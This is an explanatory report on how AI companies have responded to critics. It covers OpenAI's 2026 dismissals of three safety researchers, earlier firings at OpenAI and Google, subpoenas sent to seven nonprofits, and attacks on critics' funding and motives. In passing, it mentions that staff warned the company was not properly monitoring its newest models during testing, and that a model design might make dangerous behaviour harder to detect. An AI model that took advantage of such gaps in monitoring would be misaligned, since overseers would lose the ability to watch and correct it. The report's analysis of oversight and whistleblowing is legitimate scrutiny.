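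In a statement to NPR, OpenAI added that each of the three had broken its policies more than once, and not only in their dealings with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). OpenAI also gave NPR a memo in which an unnamed research leader told staff that the company strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations and did not dismiss people for raising concerns. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

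### How lawmakers reacted

After the first reports, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote on X that OpenAI seemed to be "firing whistleblowers". On 29 October, Casar and 19 other House Democrats sent Sam Altman 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November. They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified firing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

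The lawmakers' description of the three as "apparent whistleblowers" is a political judgement, not a legal finding. OpenAI does not have to answer their letter, because members of Congress need a committee's authority to issue a subpoena. But the lawmakers asked for much of the information that the legal test requires, and OpenAI could settle part of the dispute by answering in public.

### Did the law protect what the researchers did?

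Nobody disputes that OpenAI took an adverse action. The company also knew that the three worked with outsiders and argued for openness, since it had itself assigned Korbak to METR. It is much less certain that the law protects anything they did.

Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at the legal research group LawAI, thought the law probably did not protect the three people OpenAI had fired. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes his post at length. Bullock explained that California protects whistleblowers who report to the government, to law enforcement or within their own company, but not those who go to the press or to private groups. He knew of no law that protects disclosures to an outside safety organisation and thought there "probably shouldn't be" one. He wrote before the three had given their accounts, and he kept an open mind about whether OpenAI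 had treated them fairly because he did not know what they had shared or with whom.

One reason to agree with him is that regulators usually have a legal duty to protect the secrets they receive, while a private group may have none. Anyone can set up an organisation and say it works on AI safety, including people with ties to a competitor. If the law protected disclosures to all such groups, a lab might be unable to dismiss an engineer who had, in good faith, given one of them the full design of a model. An employee worried about a danger can also report it to the state. California's attorney general issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI over cybersecurity risks in the same week as the dismissals, so at least one authority was already interested.

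On the other hand, a state official may not be able to judge whether a new model design makes dangerous behaviour harder to spot, whereas METR and Redwood specialise in such problems. OpenAI had trusted both enough to show them internal records of the Hugging Face incident. Lawmakers could take a narrower approach than the one Bullock rejects by protecting staff who give information to an evaluator their lab has already given access, as long as both follow the agreed confidentiality terms. That would cover Korbak's conversations with METR if he stayed within his assignment, but probably not private chats with a Redwood researcher on a personal phone.

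The researchers might also have a claim based on what they said inside OpenAI. California protects a report to a manager if the employee reasonably believes that it reveals a violation of the law, and the state's newer AI law also protects some reports of grave danger. Arguing that a company should keep its models' reasoning readable may be good safety advice but fit neither category. A warning about a specific problem would be more likely to qualify. The House Democrats, citing the New York Times, wrote that two OpenAI employees had told executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If either of those employees was among the three researchers, the case that the law protected what they said would be considerably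 stronger.

### Did their safety work contribute to the dismissals?

The timing fits both sides' accounts. METR published its report on the Hugging Face incident in late August, and OpenAI dismissed METR's main contact at the company about a month later. But the article about Astra appeared days after METR's report, so a real search for a leaker would have had much the same timing.

The lack of written reasons is more troubling for OpenAI. Privacy, a possible lawsuit and the risk of revealing the secret it wants to protect are understandable reasons for a company not to tell the press exactly what a former employee did, but they don't explain why OpenAI could not give each researcher a written account in private. California generally lets employers dismiss people without giving written reasons, so OpenAI may have broken no rule, but a company with a strong case usually benefits from putting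 it on record. The claim that OpenAI gave no written reasons rests partly on the researchers' word, and only Korbak is reported to have said outright that he received nothing in writing.

OpenAI's public explanation has stayed fairly consistent. In early October it told the Wall Street Journal that the three researchers had violated policies on "accessing and handling" sensitive information. "Accessing" fits the reason Wang later said she heard, which makes it less likely that the company invented the email complaint after the researchers went public. The three heard different reasons, but these don't contradict the company's explanation, since each person could have broken the policies in a different way.

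Korbak's account is harder to fit with the company's. He heard that the problem was how he communicated with METR, but OpenAI's statement to Forlini did not link the dismissals to METR. In NPR's paraphrase, OpenAI said the mishandling "went beyond" work with an evaluator, which implies that this work was part of the complaint. Korbak could have broken confidentiality while doing an assigned job, for example by sending METR a document outside the agreed scope. Without knowing what he sent, one can't tell whether OpenAI punished him for a breach or for being too helpful.

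The evidence against Balesni has the same gap. The three wrote in their letter that he took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them, so he evidently did share something. He and OpenAI may disagree about whether he removed enough, or whether he was allowed to decide that himself. The disappearing messages do not help much either, because many people use the setting for ordinary privacy, although a security team would naturally find it suspicious during a leak investigation. The setting may also have erased messages that could have cleared the researchers or proved OpenAI's case.

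How serious Wang's conduct was depends on what "accessing" means. Keeping access that the IT department failed to remove is a minor lapse, and the department shares the blame. Opening an executive's messages once she no longer had a work reason to would be serious.

Several facts that OpenAI could supply would do more to settle the matter than further statements from either side:

- **How it chose whose phones to check.** If the security team questioned everyone who knew the details of Astra's design, the investigation looks neutral. If it went first to people known for wanting more openness, their advocacy may have contributed to the dismissals, even if the team then found real violations.
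- **What it did about similar conduct.** Other staff have probably kept access to an inbox for too long or used disappearing messages with friends at other organisations. OpenAI's defence would be much stronger if it had dismissed some of them too.
- **What the three shared.** A detailed description of a secret training method would justify a far harsher response than a general remark about how hard a model is to monitor.
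- **When managers first considered dismissal.** Records from before the article about Astra would show whether they already wanted the three to leave.

The public evidence establishes neither that OpenAI's reason was a pretext nor that the three did what the company alleges. If they sued under California's general whistleblower law, they would probably have the most difficulty showing that they had made a protected disclosure. If they showed that, and that the disclosure contributed to their firing, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. Nothing it has published so far comes close to meeting that standard.

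### Leopold Aschenbrenner and the memo to OpenAI's board

In April 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on a safety team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had spent time on one, for allegedly leaking information. It was unclear what they had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had taken part in a failed attempt to remove CEO Sam Altman a few months earlier, so office politics was another possible motive.

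Aschenbrenner gave his account on a podcast that June, as thezvi noted in *OpenAI #8*. He said the supposed leak was a harmless brainstorming document about safety, which he had shared with three outside researchers for comments after checking it for sensitive material. He also said OpenAI had earlier given him a formal warning for sending board members a memo that said the company's security was too weak to stop foreign spies. When OpenAI fired him, he said, it told him the memo was why he was being fired for sharing the document rather than warned again.

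If that is accurate, it is a clear example of a contributing factor. OpenAI might have had a real complaint about the document but fired Aschenbrenner only because of the memo, in which case it would fail to prove that it would have fired him anyway. He would also have needed to show that the law protected his memo, and weak security is not necessarily illegal. OpenAI told the New York Times in July 2024 that his concerns did not lead to his departure.

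His case can support either reading of the dismissals in 2026. OpenAI could cite it as proof that it has long enforced its rules on sharing information with outside researchers. Critics could answer that the people it dismissed under those rules have repeatedly been safety researchers. Safety researchers probably talk to outside groups more than most staff do, so they would be overrepresented even under fair enforcement. To tell which reading is right, one would need to know how OpenAI treats engineers who discuss their work with friends at other companies.

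### Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell at Google

Google and Gebru disagree about whether she resigned or was fired. Gebru co-led a team at Google that studied the ethics of AI, and in 2020 she co-wrote a paper on the biases and environmental costs of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. Google's managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google staff from it. She replied that she would agree on a date to leave unless they met certain conditions, including telling her who had objected. In December, Google told her it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her.

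Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that the paper ignored relevant research and that Gebru's team had submitted it for internal review a day before the deadline instead of the required two weeks. Colleagues replied that Google had often approved papers at short notice. If they were right, Google was enforcing a rule against Gebru that it often ignored for others, which is a common sign that the stated reason is a pretext.

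Google also said it was ending her employment sooner because of an email in which she told colleagues that the company's diversity efforts were achieving nothing. American law may have protected that email better than the paper. Federal law forbids employers from punishing people for opposing discrimination, but a paper about a technology's risks does not usually report a violation of the law. Google may therefore have cited a protected complaint as one of its reasons.

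Margaret Mitchell, who led the team with Gebru, publicly defended her and used a program to search her own work messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google locked Mitchell's account in January 2021 and dismissed her in February, saying that she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by taking confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. OpenAI's explanation in 2026 was similar but less specific about the alleged violation.

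Mitchell's search illustrates a problem for whistleblowers in general. An employee who wants to prove mistreatment needs records, but copying them may give her employer a legitimate reason to dismiss her. American courts sometimes protect employees who collect documents for a discrimination claim, depending on how the employees got the documents, how relevant the documents were and who saw them. Ines would be safer noting which records exist and letting a court or regulator demand them than sending the files to herself.

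### The OpenAI executive who opposed "adult mode"

OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president for product policy, in January 2026 on the ground that she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex. She called the allegation "absolutely false". She had opposed "adult mode", a planned feature that would let adults have sexual conversations with ChatGPT. According to the Wall Street Journal, which reported the dismissal in February, she doubted that the company could keep the feature away from teenagers or reliably block child-exploitation material. OpenAI said that her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised at work.

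An independent investigator could examine a dismissal for discrimination more easily than one for an alleged leak, because the employer would not have to reveal a trade secret. The investigator could ask what the colleague said had happened, whether anyone else had seen it and how OpenAI had dealt with similar complaints. A complaint made before she opposed adult mode would be hard to explain as a response to her objections, while one that managers encouraged afterwards would look much more like retaliation.

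## How have AI companies used legal process against outside critics?

An AI lab involved in a lawsuit can subpoena an outside critic's emails and text messages even if the critic is not a party to the case, and a small organisation may struggle to pay the legal costs of responding. In 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. Other technology companies have sued their critics.

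### How a third-party subpoena works

Suppose a rival sues Ines's lab for misleading customers about its safety testing. The lab suspects that the rival is secretly paying the campaigner who called for a public investigation. Rule 45 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which governs subpoenas in US federal lawsuits, lets the lab's lawyers demand documents, testimony, or both from the campaigner. The lawyers can sign the subpoena without asking a judge. It still carries the court's authority, and a judge can hold the campaigner in contempt for ignoring it.

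A lab can seek evidence from a campaigner without accusing them of anything. Lawsuits often depend on facts known to people outside the dispute, so a bank may have to supply a customer's records, or a former employee may have to supply an old memo. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Discovery Standing Order for Magistrate Judge Thomas S. Hixson* (2024) applies even to people and organisations not mentioned in the complaint. Hixson later handled disputes over evidence in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

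The lab may ask only for material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Order* (2026) states this test in a suit that X Corp. and xAI brought against Apple and OpenAI. In the invented case, the campaigner's messages to the rival would probably meet the test, but messages to a state senator about an unrelated bill probably would not. Judges have a lot of discretion in applying it. *Order on Motion to Quash* (2026), a ruling in an unrelated dispute over government summonses, notes that appeals courts overturn such decisions only for a clear abuse of discretion.

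A judge checks these limits only after somebody complains. The campaigner usually has 14 days to object in writing, and can then withhold the disputed documents unless the lab persuades a judge to order their release. The campaigner can also ask a judge to cancel the subpoena, through a motion to quash. Both steps normally require a lawyer. Complying does too, because someone has to search years of messages and work out which ones the law allows the campaigner to keep private. Rule 45 requires the lab's lawyers to take reasonable steps to avoid imposing an undue burden, and a judge can make them pay the campaigner's legal fees if they don't. But the campaigner must find a lawyer to request those fees, and must pay that lawyer in the meantime.

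### Musk's lawsuit and the seven nonprofits

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued it in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its purpose as a nonprofit. In February 2025 he made an unsolicited offer of $97.4 billion for the company. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI's board rejected the offer, and OpenAI filed counterclaims calling it a "sham bid" meant to hamper its fundraising. OpenAI also told the court that Musk had approached Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about financing the bid, although neither Zuckerberg nor Meta signed the letter of intent. In August a judge allowed the counterclaims to go ahead.

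The counterclaims gave OpenAI a legitimate reason to look for evidence that Musk was organising attacks on it. But OpenAI was also trying to restructure as a for-profit company, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware were deciding whether to let it. Several nonprofits were campaigning against the plan. OpenAI suspected that Musk or another competitor was paying for some of this opposition.

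*These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025), an article in The Verge, named seven nonprofits that had received subpoenas. *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics* (Belanger, 2025) used NBC News interviews to report several groups' replies. *OpenAI #15* (thezvi) reproduced a comparison of which groups had taken part in Musk's case, written by Michael Page, a former litigator and OpenAI employee. Page disclosed that he had worked with several of the groups on a letter opposing the restructuring.

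| Nonprofit | What it had done | Known links to Musk or his lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Encode | Opposed the restructuring and worked on SB 53, a California AI safety bill | Filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments; says it has never spoken to him or taken his money |
| The Midas Project | Co-published *The OpenAI Files*, a critical report, and organised an open letter | Filed no brief; denies any contact or funding |
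| Ekō | Ran a petition against the restructuring | Filed no brief; had campaigned against Musk |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology | Joined a campaign against the restructuring | Filed no brief |
| San Francisco Foundation | Led a petition asking California's attorney general to block the restructuring | Had told OpenAI months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk |
| Future of Life Institute | Campaigns on AI risk and grades AI companies on safety | Musk gave it $10 million in 2015 |
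| Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity | Opposed the restructuring | Denies any tie to Musk |

Encode argued in an amicus brief that stopping the restructuring would serve the public interest. An amicus brief lets an outsider advise the court on a legal question without being a party to the case. According to Page, Encode's brief also included information about its funding, which OpenAI could have read without sending a subpoena.

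The Future of Life Institute had the clearest financial link to Musk, a donation he had made ten years earlier. OpenAI had much weaker grounds for suspecting the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity. The coalition's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. The couple behind the company said they had named it after the street, which used to be called Tesla Street.

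### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, published the full list of nine requests to Encode so people could judge for themselves. Six concerned Musk, people and groups OpenAI associated with him, or attempts to buy OpenAI. For example, OpenAI wanted records of any role Musk had in founding Encode and any donation from him. thezvi harshly criticized the subpoenas as a whole but thought the request about Musk's donations was reasonably well drafted.

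OpenAI's other three requests went further. It asked for documents showing all of Encode's funders, with the date and amount of each contribution. It asked for every document and communication about OpenAI's governance or structure, including possible changes to it. It also asked for everything about SB 53 or the bill's "potential impact on OpenAI".

The funding request had a plausible purpose, since a list limited to donations in Musk's name would have missed any money he gave through an intermediary. OpenAI also asked only for documents "sufficient to show" the funding, so Encode could have answered with a list of donors instead of searching for every email about them. That list would still have exposed donors with no connection to Musk.

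The purpose of the governance request is less clear. OpenAI already had its governance records, so it would mainly have learned what its critics were saying about its governance, and to whom. The Midas Project received a similar request. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said that complying would practically have meant listing every journalist, congressional office, partner organisation, former employee and member of the public it had spoken to about the restructuring.

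Some of those people were insiders. Field reported that *The OpenAI Files* drew on confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees. Most of them would still have owed the company confidentiality. A judge can let only a party's outside lawyers see sensitive documents, but a source deciding whether to talk to a nonprofit cannot count on that. The subpoenas could therefore deter insiders who never received one.

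OpenAI also reportedly asked Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology about two other California bills. One was SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The other was AB 501, which might have blocked OpenAI's restructuring.

### The visits to Calvin and Johnston

One evening in August 2025, a sheriff's deputy knocked on Nathan Calvin's door at dinnertime with subpoenas for him personally and for Encode, where he was general counsel. Encode had three full-time employees. Calvin called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life, according to *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025). He stayed quiet about the details until the governor had signed SB 53 at the end of September because he wanted the debate to be about the bill.

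Kwon said that OpenAI's law firm had used its usual vendor, that deputies often work part-time delivering legal papers, and that someone had called Calvin beforehand to arrange a time. Home visits were not unusual in this lawsuit. *Musk Accuses OpenAI Ex-Exec Of Subpoena 'Cat And Mouse'* (Eslinger, 2025) reports that Musk's side tried 11 times to hand a subpoena to a former interim chief executive of OpenAI before a judge allowed delivery by FedEx. The deputy's visit is therefore weak evidence of intimidation, however frightening it was.

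On 19 August, while Johnston was in California, his roommate texted that a man was at their door in Oklahoma with legal documents. Johnston later received two 15-page subpoenas by email, one for him and one for The Midas Project, where he was the only employee. The group had brought in less than $75,000 the year before, so a $20,000 legal bill would have taken more than a quarter of that. Lawyers represented Encode for free, which Calvin estimated saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars.

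Johnston then tried to buy insurance against legal costs. He said that every insurer turned him down, and that at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. "It kind of made us uninsurable," he told Field. Belanger reported that the insurers had reacted to news coverage, so the publicity may have mattered as much as the subpoena. OpenAI may not have foreseen the refusals, but they left a one-person group uninsured against any later lawsuit, even though no court had found that it had done anything wrong.

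### OpenAI's defence and a dissent from inside

Kwon defended the subpoenas on X after Calvin went public in October. He argued that Encode had inserted itself into the lawsuit by filing its brief, had not fully disclosed its funding, and might be working with OpenAI's competitors. He called a subpoena in those circumstances "a routine step in litigation" and pointed out that it was not a lawsuit against Encode or Calvin.

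Asked about the other groups, Kwon said that several organisations, some of them new, had campaigned in support of Musk's opposition to the restructuring, and he gave The Midas Project as an example of a new one. Johnston replied that the group was 19 months old and had once called OpenAI "saintly in comparison" with Musk's lab, xAI. Its age puts its founding around March 2024, soon after Musk first sued OpenAI, so Kwon was roughly right about the timing. But OpenAI's plans were already attracting a lot of attention by then, and a new watchdog could easily have formed without Musk's help.

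Kwon also denied that the subpoenas were about SB 53. He wrote that OpenAI had not opposed the bill and had only suggested ways to harmonise it with other rules. The company had asked California, in a letter to the governor's office, to treat developers as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined a framework such as the European Union's code of practice. Calvin argued that this could have exempted OpenAI and other major developers from the bill's main requirements. If so, OpenAI had a strong interest in knowing what the bill's supporters were telling legislators, whatever its reason for issuing the subpoenas.

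Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, criticized the company on X in a personal capacity. Writing "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career", he said that "this doesn't seem great". He agreed that Musk was out to get OpenAI, but thought the company could fight him using what was already public. He said OpenAI should have learned from the 2024 exit agreements, which he considered its worst crisis, never to appear to target "the little guy". thezvi did not think Achiam's fear for his career reflected badly on OpenAI, since most employers expect staff to keep criticism inside the company.

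### What the judges and the trial decided

No judge appears to have ruled on whether the nonprofits had to comply. Encode objected in writing, told OpenAI that Musk did not fund it, and refused to hand over any documents. Calvin said that OpenAI never replied. Kwon's account differed slightly. He said that the two sides' lawyers had civil exchanges, and that Encode's lawyer denied having some of the material and refused to provide the rest. He added that most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered, but the period for gathering evidence had closed.

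In August 2025 a judge who had earlier allowed OpenAI to seek evidence about Musk's bid said the court was reconsidering, "having seen the scope of the discovery" that OpenAI was attempting, Field reported. On 29 August a magistrate judge blocked further requests about the bid and Meta's role in it until later in the case, Koenig (2025) reported in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*. Musk's lawyers had argued that OpenAI already had the relevant documents from Musk and xAI, Malay Mail (2025) reported.

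Calvin cited the judge's criticism, but it supports his complaint only partly, because the dispute was about Musk's bid, not SB 53 or the nonprofits' donors. The criticism is relevant to OpenAI's last request to Encode, which concerned the bid. The Future of Life Institute still received a subpoena on 2 October, more than a month after the ruling. Its president, Max Tegmark, had received one in August.

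Musk's lawsuit went to trial in 2026, but the verdict did not settle whether he had worked with the nonprofits. On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony, the jury found that he had sued too late and did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its original mission, Fortune (2026) reported. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it. The jurors also did not rule on OpenAI's defence that Musk himself had acted improperly, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. That defence concerned his attempts to hire away OpenAI's staff, so a ruling on it would have revealed little about the nonprofits.

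OpenAI does not appear to have published any evidence from the subpoenas that Musk funded or directed the seven groups. Even after a countersuit and a trial, it has shown the public little more than it had at the start. This does not rule out coordination, since Encode and The Midas Project withheld much of what OpenAI wanted. In April 2026 Kwon asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate "improper and anti-competitive behavior" by Musk, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). The states and Musk would pay for such an inquiry, and Musk can afford it better than a three-person nonprofit can.

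### Was OpenAI looking for evidence or trying to intimidate?

The choice of targets fits both explanations. Page observed that the groups he knew of had all campaigned against the restructuring, and he thought the connection to Musk's lawsuit was a red herring. But if Musk had been secretly organising the campaign, the campaigners would also have been the obvious people to ask.

Ray Seilie, a litigator whom NBC News interviewed, thought OpenAI was sincere. He said that if it had wanted to harass Calvin, it could have made him answer questions under oath for a full day, but it asked only for documents. That is some evidence of sincerity, although a company can pressure a critic without using every means it has. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, doubted that the information was relevant. He told Field that it was "really hard" to see how Musk's funding of nonprofits would matter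 to the lawsuit, and that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the groups' legal fees.

The wording of the requests is better evidence than the choice of targets. When OpenAI asked Encode about an open letter on OpenAI's restructuring, it limited the request to any involvement by Musk or his associates. When it asked about SB 53, it demanded all documents and mentioned Musk only as an example of what to include. Kwon explained that lawyers normally begin by asking for "all" documents and then negotiate a narrower set. That is common practice, but it does not explain why OpenAI narrowed the open letter request from the start and not the SB 53 request.

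OpenAI already had some answers about ties to Musk before it sent the subpoenas. The San Francisco Foundation had told OpenAI at a meeting that the foundation had no relationship with him. Ekō had written that small donations from individuals made up over 70% of its funding and that it had run several campaigns against Musk that year. OpenAI was entitled to check these statements, but it could have asked about Musk alone. Judith Bell, the foundation's chief impact officer, said the company instead asked for everything connected to OpenAI's structure and governance.

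OpenAI did not press its demands either. In the same lawsuit, Hixson ordered Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, to produce a disputed memo, and Gonzalez Rogers upheld the order, according to MLex (2025). OpenAI seems never to have sought a similar order against Encode. It may have accepted Encode's denial, or expected to lose after the ruling in August. But Kwon was still saying in October that the company wanted to know who was behind Encode, so it is odd that OpenAI did not ask a judge to make the group answer.

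Timothy Lee, a journalist who said he had covered similar cases for 20 years, suggested that OpenAI may have hired lawyers who are always this aggressive and failed to supervise them. Altman gave a similar account of the 2024 exit agreements, but he apologised for those, whereas Kwon defended the subpoenas after reading them.

OpenAI had good grounds to ask Encode about Musk, but weaker grounds to ask groups that, unlike Encode, had filed no brief. The demand for every document about SB 53 is the hardest to justify as a search for evidence about Musk, and it came while legislators were still debating the bill. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that OpenAI wanted to intimidate the other side or learn its lobbying strategy. Proving this would probably require messages between OpenAI and its lawyers, which attorney-client privilege normally keeps secret.

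### Clearview AI's subpoenas in 2021

Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition to police forces and is not an AI lab in the sense used here, had used the same tactic four years earlier. People whose photos it had collected from the internet were suing it in Illinois under the state's biometric privacy law. Clearview subpoenaed two transparency groups, Open the Government and Lucy Parsons Labs, and the researcher Freddy Martinez for their correspondence, including messages to journalists. None of them was a party to the case, but their public records requests had helped bring the company to public attention.

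Politico reported on the subpoenas in September 2021, and Clearview withdrew them soon afterwards, evidently deciding that it could defend itself without the documents. Publicity probably worked faster than a motion to quash would have, and it cost the groups nothing. OpenAI faced far more publicity in October 2025 but stood by its requests, which by then it could no longer enforce.

### X Corp.'s lawsuits against its critics

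A company can also sue a critic, which is more dangerous for the critic, who may have to pay damages. X Corp., which runs the social network X, did this twice in 2023. Musk owned X Corp., but his AI company xAI did not buy it until March 2025, so neither suit began as an AI lab's response to a critic. xAI acquired both disputes with the purchase.

X Corp. first sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had reported on hate speech on X. It claimed that the group had broken X's terms of service by collecting posts automatically and had gained improper access to data from an outside analytics company. It did not sue for defamation, which would have required it to show that the reports were false. X Corp. sought tens of millions of dollars for advertising it said it had lost. In March 2024 Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case, partly under California's anti-SLAPP law, and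 wrote that the suit was about "punishing the Defendants for their speech". X Corp. appealed.

In November 2023 X Corp. sued Media Matters, a group that monitors conservative media, after the group published screenshots of major companies' advertisements beside pro-Nazi posts. X Corp. said that the group had engineered these pairings by following only extremist accounts and large brands, then refreshing the page until the advertisements appeared. This answered the criticism more directly than X Corp. had in the first case, because it disputed how the group had reached its findings. X Corp. sued in federal court in Texas, where the state's anti-SLAPP law does not apply. Judge Reed O'Connor refused to dismiss the case in August 2024.

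X Corp. also demanded information about Media Matters' donors, much as OpenAI later did with Encode's. O'Connor ordered the group to provide it, but in October 2024 a federal appeals court put the order on hold, finding that the demand was probably out of proportion to the needs of the case. That ruling does not bind judges in California, but it suggests that Encode would have had a good chance of keeping its donors private, since Media Matters was a defendant and Encode was not even a party.

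Media Matters laid off staff in 2024. By July 2025, twenty months after X Corp. sued, the group had spent about $15 million on legal fees and was considering whether to close, the New York Times reported. Some of that money went to fighting government investigations that followed the same article. No court had yet decided whether the article was unfair. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, by contrast, had the protection of California's law and won at the first stage.

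## How are critics' funding, motives and competence attacked?

Most attacks on critics' credibility concern who pays them, what they stand to gain, or how much they know. A company doesn't have to follow a court's rules to make these attacks, as it does when it sues a critic or demands their messages, and investors, politicians and commentators with no tie to the company can join in. Companies and their allies have also tried to keep critics from gaining or holding positions of power.

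Some attacks are public, such as OpenAI's suggestion in court that its nonprofit critics had ties to Musk. Others are hard to verify, such as the rumours that Jasmine Wang said were going around OpenAI after it dismissed her. The cases below are public enough to check.

### Funding: the Tarbell fellows and Anthropic's investors

Attacks on critics' funding build on the fact that a few wealthy donors pay for much of the AI safety work done outside the labs. Many of these donors have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find ways to do the most good and often treats AI as a threat to human survival. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run it, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. The Survival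 and Flourishing Fund advises Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder and early investor in Anthropic.

NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) described the subpoenas to at least seven groups. OpenAI then complained privately to NBC about who paid the reporter, according to Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025). The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which places early-career journalists in newsrooms for several months, had paid the reporter. Tarbell gets part of its funding from the Future of Life Institute, one of the nonprofits in the story. NBC then quietly added a disclosure to the article.

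OpenAI was right about the connection, and NBC's readers should have known about it from the start. But by Tani's account, the company's complaint was not about the reporting's accuracy. Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, said the centre never directs coverage and that OpenAI was trying to discredit the journalism "instead of addressing the factual findings". OpenAI declined to comment to Semafor.

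People familiar with the arrangements at NBC, Bloomberg and The Verge's parent company said that the outlets' own editors supervise the fellows. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, which is critical of Tarbell, accepts that fellows' stories go through the same fact-checking as anyone else's. Its better argument is that a donor could get a subject more coverage by funding reporters, without influencing the content of any story. NBC announced major layoffs in October 2025, a month after it took on a Tarbell fellow whose salary it did not have to pay.

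Tani had a similar worry and thought editors should hesitate before accepting reporters paid by a group with a point of view. Semafor had briefly taken a fellow and published none of the fellow's work. But Tani also credited the fellows with real scoops, including some critical of Anthropic. Comparing their stories with those of other reporters on the same desks would be a better way to check for bias than looking at a list of donors.

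A broader accusation is that the money serves a rival lab. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) made this claim in the Washington Examiner in September 2026. That month, the conservative outlet The Daily Wire quoted a more detailed version from the researcher Parker Thayer. It concerned Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about AI. Thayer noticed that staff of three groups had shared Coxon's posts within 15 minutes, and that all three groups had benefited from grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended to Tallinn. He counted $516,000 for Encode in 2025, more than $2.5 million for the AI Futures Project since 2024, and $2 million for the AI Policy Network's charitable affiliate.

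Thayer took these figures from the organisations' own websites, so the groups were not hiding their donor. The grants show that three campaign groups share a funder, Tallinn, who also has a stake in Anthropic, but not that he tells the groups what to say or acts for the company. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, which would have held up Anthropic as well. An investor who cared only about his shares would be unlikely to pay for campaigns to restrict the company's main product unless he expected the restrictions to hurt its competitors more.

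### Motive: David Sacks and "regulatory capture"

On 14 October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that "Anthropic is running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that a company gains influence over the rules for its industry and uses them against competitors. Sacks was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, that called for some fear of AI. Sacks also held Anthropic mainly responsible for a wave of state AI laws that he said was damaging start-ups.

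In this case, the critic was itself an AI lab and its accuser worked for the government. That made the accusation more threatening than one from a competitor, because the government buys AI systems and decides how to regulate them.

Clark said he found the attack perplexing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a longer answer a week later. He listed areas where the company agreed with the administration, mentioned its $200 million agreement with the Defense Department, and said Anthropic would prefer a single national standard to differing state laws. He also said start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so the company had no reason to harm them. Anthropic had supported SB 53, the California AI safety law, but that law's main requirements apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

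Amodei's best argument against the charge is SB 53's revenue threshold, because a law that burdens Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta while largely sparing small companies is a poor way to keep small companies out. A more careful version of the charge would be that SB 53 burdens Anthropic less than its large rivals, because Anthropic already did much of what the law requires, and that a reputation for caution helps it sell to cautious customers. Both claims are probably true. But a company that sincerely believed in a safety rule would also follow it before the law required it to, so these advantages don't show whether Anthropic's concern for safety or its commercial interest came first.

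The New York Times reported in November 2025 that Sacks and his investment firm held stakes in hundreds of companies with links to AI, many of which could gain from lighter regulation. Sacks denied having a conflict of interest. Financial interests, whether Sacks's investments or Anthropic's sales, do not make Sacks wrong about Anthropic or Clark wrong about AI.

### Competence: Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon, aged 27, worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and explained why in seven posts on X. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hajdari's *'A gamble with our lives'*, a Euronews article, also quotes him as saying that the solution might require a temporary ban on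 improving AI's capabilities. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

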